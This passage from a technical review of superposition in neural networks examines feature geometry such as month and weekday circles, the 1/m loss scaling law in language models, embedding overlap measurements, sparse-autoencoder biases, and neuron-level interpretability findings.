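The interference is proportional to the signal and supplies exactly the part that the shorter direction vector leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, in which the directions overlap but a linear decoder can still recover the features. The earlier result that a linear network gains nothing by storing more than m features assumed independent features, whose covariance matrix has rank n.

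The two solutions also need weights of different sizes. Filtering requires a vector of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about n, the number of features. In the optimal linear solution, which uses correlations, they add up to m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the squared weights, therefore favours the linear solution, and more strongly when there are more features per dimension.

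Real text satisfies the rank condition only approximately. The first m patterns account for much of the variation, and the rest appears as errors that the ReLU and bias must remove. Both mechanisms can therefore operate in one network, even for a single word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. When one of these words was the only active feature, the network barely reconstructed it. On real passages, the network's output explained more than half of the variance in whether each word appeared, because related words contributed to the readout. The interference improved the reconstruction for 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

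The months gave the clearest case of linear superposition. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and PCA of the raw word data already places the months in order around a circle. A network with 1,000 dimensions arranged its month directions in the same way, and a linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in whether each month appeared. The direction for "Christmas" lay near the one for "December", so interference from "December" raised the readout for "Christmas". When all 12 months appeared together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, as in the example with two positive and two negative overlaps.

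Words with related meanings also formed clusters. Prieto and colleagues plotted the 10,000 directions with UMAP, a method designed to flatten high-dimensional points onto a page while keeping neighbours together. With 200 dimensions, verbs, names and sports terms formed distinct clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the network was trained with weight decay. UMAP can exaggerate clusters, but two other projection methods gave similar pictures.

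Linear superposition was still the exception. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half of the variance for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a non-linear decoder, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably did not reach it with either.

### What happens as the network gets wider

On the same data, a wider network relies less on correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues showed this with 12 artificial features, one for each month, whose firing probabilities depended on a hidden position around the year. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension. Six is the smallest width at which all 12 features can have antipodal partners.

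Different groups of words lose their structure at different widths. In the network trained on text, the directions for the months became perpendicular while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern. Going from 200 to 800 dimensions also reduced the words per dimension from 50 to 12.5, so the clusters at 800 could be weaker because of the lower ratio rather than the greater width.

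A wider language model presumably stores more features, so the number of patterns in the data matters more than the number of dimensions alone. If a few hundred broad themes explain most of what occurs together, a model with 4,096 dimensions has room for all of them and thousands of dimensions left over. The remaining dimensions would hold details that the themes do not predict, and the theory of independent features might be a reasonable approximation for those details. If instead useful patterns keep appearing among rarer and rarer features, a wider model would always have new correlations to use. We cannot tell from the experiments with 10,000 words which is true of a language model. The results do suggest that more context helps, since combining more text into each input increased the average number of active words but reduced the number of patterns needed to explain 95% of the variance.

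The training objective may matter too. The toy model only has to reproduce its input, so once every feature has its own dimension, the objective doesn't reward keeping the months in a circle. Predicting words does reward representing which words occur together, however many dimensions the model has. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and from this they derive the month circle for high-dimensional word embeddings. At moderate width, the circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, such as the season, that also affects which other words appear. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries,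 including one that places celestial objects on a sphere. If this theory is right, a wide language model could keep such shapes even where it has enough dimensions.

A network can arrange its features in an orderly way without storing them accurately. In the experiments on Wikipedia text, words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed clusters by meaning. A crowded network can apparently learn which topic a rare word belongs to before it can distinguish the word from others on that topic.

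### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts or two parts that are never active together. The paper proposes a version of superposition in which each feature occupies a small subspace and different subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

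To find features that span more than one dimension, "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" grouped sparse-autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results with PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

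They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. In the early layers of both models, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle and setting the rest of it to its average changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 questions right, so a model can form them even if it can't do this arithmetic.

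A circle of weekdays also need not represent continuous time. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's representation towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large. Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it the same distance in a different direction changed the prediction by one or two hours. When they moved an early layer's activation steadily around the circle, the model's behaviour changed in steps, with little change near each weekday. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

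The toy model can partly account for the circular arrangement of weekday features. A weekday token names only one day, so the seven features are anticorrelated at that token, and Elhage and colleagues observed that very few dimensions can hold many features that are never active together. But if the days are equally common and never active together, every order around the circle has the same loss. The toy model therefore doesn't explain why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, unless the features also include information about the surrounding text, where nearby days occur together.

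The order can also come from the calculation a network performs. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so the inputs had no useful correlations, yet the first network arranged its numbers in circles and the second learned a map. The networks stored sines, cosines and coordinates because their calculations required them. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the subspace that held these values, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the map task and from 100% to 94% on addition. When they removed that subspace, accuracy fell to 22% and 3%. We therefore can't tell from the shape alone whether a circle reflects the statistics of the data or a calculation.

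### Whether this geometry lies outside the superposition hypothesis

Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), a blog post written at Apollo Research, argues that superposition doesn't explain how the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are arranged. Suppose an SAE identified every feature perfectly. We could tell someone what each feature is and when it fires, and ask them to place the features in any nearly perpendicular directions. Their activation space would contain the right features, but the weekdays would be out of order and related features would no longer be close together. Mendel argues that a model could do less with this copy, so a full explanation has to include where the directions lie. The missing explanation might be a collection of special cases, an addition to superposition, or a theory that replaces it.

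One of Engels's co-authors replied that interesting geometry was rare in the plots they had inspected, which covered 500 groups from GPT-2 and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. Most of the GPT-2 groups showed nothing obvious, and in Mistral only the days and months were clearly interesting. Grouping directions by how often they fired together, instead of by their cosine similarity, produced no interesting groups. The co-author acknowledged that the method might have missed structure, and the plots showed only two dimensions at a time. By contrast, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls curved geometry "abundant".

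Circles are rare, but that counters only part of Mendel's argument, which also relies on related features tending to lie close together. This tendency appears to be widespread, and it is enough to rule out the idea that features' directions are unrelated to their meaning.

A later review of the post objected that the correlations between features already contain all the interesting structure. This is trivially true if "correlations" means the overlaps between feature directions, which determine the whole arrangement up to a rotation. But if the word means how often features fire together, the claim is substantial, because a theory then has to derive the overlaps from those frequencies, as Prieto and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues do for the months of the year.

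Their success suggests that the toy model can explain much of this geometry, even though the theory of independent features cannot. The model's best arrangement of directions depends on the correlations in the data. Geometry that a network needs for a calculation is harder for the toy model to explain, because the model never calculates anything with its features.

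## Measurements in trained language models

Researchers have tested few of these predictions on real language models. In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues checked the 1/m law against four families of open-weight models. This test builds on their toy experiments, in which they controlled how much superposition a network used.

### Setting the degree of superposition

In the toy experiments behind the 1/m law, Liu and colleagues used a negative version of weight decay to push the length of each direction vector towards one. A network trained this way represented every feature, which they call strong superposition. With enough ordinary weight decay, a network kept roughly its m most common features and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. The larger networks had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, and the smaller ones had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions.

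Under weak superposition, almost all of the loss comes from dropped features:

L ≈ ⟨v²⟩ Σ pᵢ, summed over the dropped features

If the firing probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this sum shrinks as m^−(α−1). The loss doesn't follow a power law when the frequencies don't. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m in every case, with fitted exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that declined exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline.

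In the strongly superposed networks, the more common features, about m²/2 of them, ended up with vectors slightly longer than one. That is close to the largest number of vectors an equiangular tight frame can hold. The vectors' mean squared overlap was near the theoretical minimum, but random vectors come almost as close when n is much larger than m. The variance of the absolute overlaps is more informative, because it is about 0.36/m for random vectors and zero for an equiangular tight frame. In most of the smaller networks it was well below the random value, so training had moved the directions closer to such a frame than they were at the start. The exceptions had very unequal feature frequencies, which make it worthwhile to place common features further from the others.

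The negative decay forced these networks into strong superposition, but language models train without negative decay. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the loss function used for predicting text might have a similar effect, since a model can lower an unlikely token's score by giving that token a vector that points away from the others.

### The output matrices of four model families

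A language model ends with an output matrix, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the model's final vector is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

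The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, although the values were too noisy for them to fit a line. Every row had a non-zero length, and the vocabularies were much larger than the widths. They concluded from this that language models are in strong superposition.

A matrix of random numbers would pass the same tests, because its rows have non-zero lengths and their mean squared overlap is 1/m. The variance of the absolute overlaps could show whether training had arranged the rows more evenly than chance, as it did in the toy networks, but Liu and colleagues plotted only the mean squared overlap for the language models.

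A model can also have more rows than dimensions without having more features than dimensions, because a token can combine several features. The row for "cats" might be the sum of a direction for cats and a direction for plurals. As an extreme case, suppose a model has 4,096 perpendicular features, and each token's row contains every one of them, with a plus or minus sign chosen by a coin flip. The rows would then have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, even though no two features overlap.

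Overlaps between rows also don't measure interference between tokens unless one first subtracts the average row. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax's output unchanged. For example, if the rows have length one and are nearly perpendicular, adding to each the same length-one vector, perpendicular to them all, raises the cosine similarity of a typical pair to about 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions that makes the mean squared overlap about a thousand times larger, but the model's predictions stay the same. Liu and colleagues rescaled the rows to length one without subtracting the average row.

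### What a loss exponent near one shows

The evidence from the models' losses is stronger. Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀

The fit used the same C and a for all the models, but a separate constant L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L₀ is necessary because text is partly unpredictable, so even an infinitely wide model would have some loss. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04.

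They inferred a similar value from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size. The reducible part of these models' loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, and the number of parameters grows as m^2.52. The reducible loss therefore falls as 1/m^0.88, with an uncertainty of ± 0.06 in the exponent. Both values are below 1 by about twice their stated uncertainty.

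The measured losses count against the possibility that a model of width m represents only the m most common tokens and ignores the rest. Liu and colleagues found that the frequency of the i-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/i. At those frequencies, ignoring the rarer tokens would add a term proportional to ln(n/m) to the loss, where n is the number of distinct tokens, and each doubling of the width would reduce the loss by the same amount. Under a 1/m law, each doubling reduces the loss by half as much as the one before. The measured losses fell nearly in a straight line when plotted against 1/m, which fits the 1/m law.

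But the comparison is valid only if tokens are the features. The frequencies of a model's internal features are unknown, and if they fell as 1/i^1.9, a model that represented only the m most common features would also have an exponent of 0.9. The exponent alone is therefore not enough to distinguish weak superposition with steeply declining frequencies from strong superposition.

These models also cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. The number of parameters in a transformer is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, the number of layers must grow roughly as √m. Doubling the width therefore comes with about 43% more layers and almost six times as many parameters. The loss could fall because the vectors are wider, because more layers process them, or for both reasons.

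Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and split the reducible loss into two parts, one from representing features in a limited width and one from processing them in a limited number of layers. They argue that designers choose widths and depths that roughly balance the two parts, so both should shrink at similar rates. This explains how a 1/m law could hold in models that also grow deeper, but it assumes that the width part falls as 1/m, which is what the data were supposed to show. Training models of different widths with the same number of layers would test that assumption more cleanly. Liu and colleagues also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, because designers of models that large have mostly added layers rather than width.

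A 1/m law can also arise without superposition. In another theory that Liu and colleagues discuss, many parts of a wide network perform the same task with independent errors, and averaging their outputs makes the squared error fall as 1/m. They consider this theory relevant mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

The toy model uses squared error, while language models use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. To connect the two, Liu and colleagues imagine that the final vector has length one and points exactly along the row of the correct token i. If the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is then about

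½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ/‖Wᵢ‖)² e^(−‖Wᵢ‖)

where W now stands for the rows of the output matrix. The squared overlaps shrink as 1/m, so the sum does too, provided the lengths of the rows stay the same. They found that the average length did not depend much on model size.

The approximation also requires the sum of e^(−‖Wᵢ‖) over all the other tokens to be small. With 50,000 tokens, the rows must be longer than about 11 for that sum to fall below one. The derivation also assumes a final vector of length one, but a standard normalisation layer, before its learned scaling, produces a vector of length √m. With that length, random rows of length one and 4,096 dimensions, the loss in this idealised setting would be practically zero. A 1/m law for cross-entropy therefore depends on how the lengths of the vectors change with width, and the measured exponent supports the argument more than this derivation does.

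A more specific test, based on the theory of partial representation, is to look for a bend in the plot of loss against width. If language models have about 100 active features out of a million, the estimated critical width is 920. In the toy model, loss falls more slowly with width below this point, with an exponent of only about 0.4 at a width of 512. The smallest models in the comparison have widths between 500 and 1,000, so a plot with enough models in this range might show the bend, but fitting one exponent to all the models would hide it.

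Liu and colleagues also point to nGPT, a transformer design that keeps its vectors at length one, much as negative weight decay does in the toy model. nGPT performs better and trains faster than a standard transformer, as one would expect if superposition helps. But the design also constrains the hidden vectors, so its advantage could have other causes.

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is another way to relate width to loss. Sarkar and Deka argue that a student narrower than a critical width hits a loss floor because it has no room for some of the teacher's features. But a narrow student would also do worse because it has fewer parameters and does less computation per token. A floor therefore supports their explanation only if it appears at the predicted width and height. Predicting either requires knowing how many features the teacher has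 and how often they fire, and the predicted losses were far off even in toy networks, where both are known.

### Token embeddings in dozens of models

The embedding matrix of a language model contains the vector that each token contributes to the residual stream at the start. Guha measured the cosine similarities between these vectors in dozens of open models and summarised each model by ε, the mean similarity plus two standard deviations.

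The models fell into two groups. In one, ε was above 0.2 and the mean similarity was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of these models use the same matrix for input and output, and most are relatively narrow. In the other group, ε was below 0.1 and the similarities clustered around zero. No model had an ε between 0.1 and 0.2. The largest similarities in the second group tended to be between related tokens, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", so training had changed the vectors from their random starting points in meaningful ways.

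The first group is hard to reconcile with mean squared overlaps of 1/m in output matrices. The mean square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so a mean similarity of 0.1 implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.01, which is about 20 times 1/m in 2,048 dimensions. If a model uses the same matrix for input and output, its output matrix must have these large overlaps too. Such models may account for some of the noise in Liu and colleagues' measurements.

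Guha takes the high similarities as evidence that these models do not use superposition in their embeddings. But a component shared by all the vectors could produce high similarities without making the tokens harder to distinguish. Subtracting the mean vector would show how much of the similarity comes from this shared component.

For the second group, Guha estimates each model's capacity with the formula fitted to optimised vectors, now solved for the number of directions:

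n = m exp(mε²/1.29)

For Llama 2 7B, with m = 4,096 and ε = 0.0645, this gives about 2.2 billion directions. Guha's preferred version has four fitted parameters instead of one and gives 40 million. The two versions fit the packing experiments almost equally well, but those experiments went up to only 32,000 vectors, far below either estimate. Small changes in ε matter even more. In 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimated capacity from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha therefore warns against trusting the absolute values and recommends using the estimates only to compare models.

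Even as a comparison, the measure has a serious problem, because it gives a model a higher capacity when its token vectors overlap more. For random vectors, ε is 2/√m, so mε² = 4 at any width, and the one-parameter formula gives about 22 directions per dimension, or 90,000 for m = 4,096. Llama 2 7B's estimate is so large because its vectors overlap about twice as much as random ones, but more overlap is not a good reason to conclude that it has room for more features.

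Guha also observed that wider models in the second group tend to have a smaller ε, and suggested, among other explanations, that they might favour reliable retrieval over capacity. Random vectors would show the same trend, since 2/√m falls from 0.044 in 2,048 dimensions to 0.022 in 8,192. Testing whether wider models have a smaller ε than their width alone explains would require comparing each model with random vectors of the same width.

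Guha treats the link between embeddings and the rest of the residual stream as a hypothesis. Embeddings are a fixed list with one vector per token, while later layers add features that depend on context. Features in those layers could overlap quite differently.

### The true features are unknown

Researchers measure tokens because they can list every one. Testing the interference formula σ² ≈ E⟨v²⟩/m inside the residual stream would require knowing each feature's direction, how often and how strongly it fires, and the vector along which later layers read it. Researchers have to estimate all of these in a language model, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

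An autoencoder's training objective can distort the quantities that the theory is about. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, A and B, each of which fires at strength 1, sometimes alone and sometimes with the other. An accurate dictionary would have two entries, with a total activity of 2 when both features fire. If the autoencoder adds a third entry halfway between A and B, it can reconstruct the same vector with only that entry active, at 1.41. Training that penalises activity or limits the number of active entries therefore favours adding the third entry. That entry has an overlap of 0.71 with each of the others, so someone measuring the dictionary would count three features and find superposition in a model that has none.

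The extra entry also lowers the estimate of E, because two active features then count as one. This error is most likely for features that occur together, and the theory of independent features is already weakest for them.

The overlaps in a dictionary can also be left over from its random starting point. If training barely moves the directions, their mean squared overlap will stay near 1/m regardless of the model. An autoencoder has its own encoder, so false readings among its entries show how well that encoder separates the features. The model's later layers may read the features more or less accurately.

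*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the field for general readers, notes that different teams mapping the features of the same model got different results. Features that looked precise also turned out to be vague. For example, one for "God" responded to loosely religious or awe-inspiring text and sometimes to unrelated text. Such a feature could still be real, but its firing probability depends on which of those responses one counts.

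One partial remedy is to train the autoencoder on a toy network with similar values of n, m and E, whose true features are known, and measure how far its estimates are off. This would give a correction for independent features, but text contains dependencies that the toy data lack. Another is to change a direction in the language model and observe how the model behaves. This can show that the model uses the direction, but not how many other features there are.

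Even a perfect list of features would not make the connections between them easy to understand. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that layers would still write and read those features through a low-dimensional residual stream. If one layer writes feature i along wᵢ and a later layer reads feature j along rⱼ, the direct connection between them has strength rⱼ·wᵢ. When there are more features than dimensions, some unwanted connections are as unavoidable as overlaps, even if the reading and writing directions differ.

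Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and broke it down into direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. They rated each connection by how much it affected the outputs and whether it helped, which separates useful connections from irrelevant or harmful ones. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A large overlap between two such features may not harm the model's predictions, so even knowing the correct overlaps would not be enough to calculate how much harm interference causes.

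### What neurons imply about the residual stream

Neurons, unlike features, are easy to list. Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. In several recent studies, researchers argue that these neurons are easier to understand than the superposition hypothesis led people to expect.

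In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata presents them as a rough guide. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

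*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one role that accounts for nearly all of their effect, though some have several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

A neuron's output can also be simpler than the range of inputs that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

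Later work on InceptionV1 weakens part of the original case for the toy model. Elhage and colleagues' main evidence was that neurons in real networks, particularly InceptionV1, respond to unrelated things. Cammarata now attributes most of the confusing neurons in that network's late layers to flaws in its architecture. Cammarata fixed these flaws without changing the model's size or training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than ones that combined unrelated things. In the toy model, by contrast, independent features share dimensions when there are too few for all of them, and only correlated features merge.

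These results about neurons do not determine whether the residual stream uses superposition. Neurons have preferred axes because each applies its non-linear function to a single number. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a study of neurons cannot show that the stream's individual coordinates have meanings.

Neurons that each had one clear meaning could even make the residual stream more crowded. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in total, all writing to the same 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 output vectors per dimension. If each neuron wrote a different feature, most of those features would have to overlap.

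Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This supports the assumption that a feature has one direction throughout the residual stream, and it means that features from different layers compete for the same space. Neuron outputs also give researchers a set of directions that does not depend on how an autoencoder was trained. Comparing the overlaps between these directions with those between random vectors would avoid one source of error in current measurements.

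Researchers would still need to work out which neuron outputs count as separate features. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the loss rose by only 2.9%. If Llama-3.1-8B also relied on the strongest 7.8%, about 36,000 of its neurons would matter for each token, hundreds of times the 50 to 150 active entries that autoencoders found at a single layer. If those neurons wrote 36,000 independent features of equal strength, and all of them stayed in the residual stream, the interference in each readout would have a standard deviation about three times the signal. The features would then be almost unreadable, so either the outputs of many neurons must combine into far fewer features, or later layers must erase or ignore most of those outputs.
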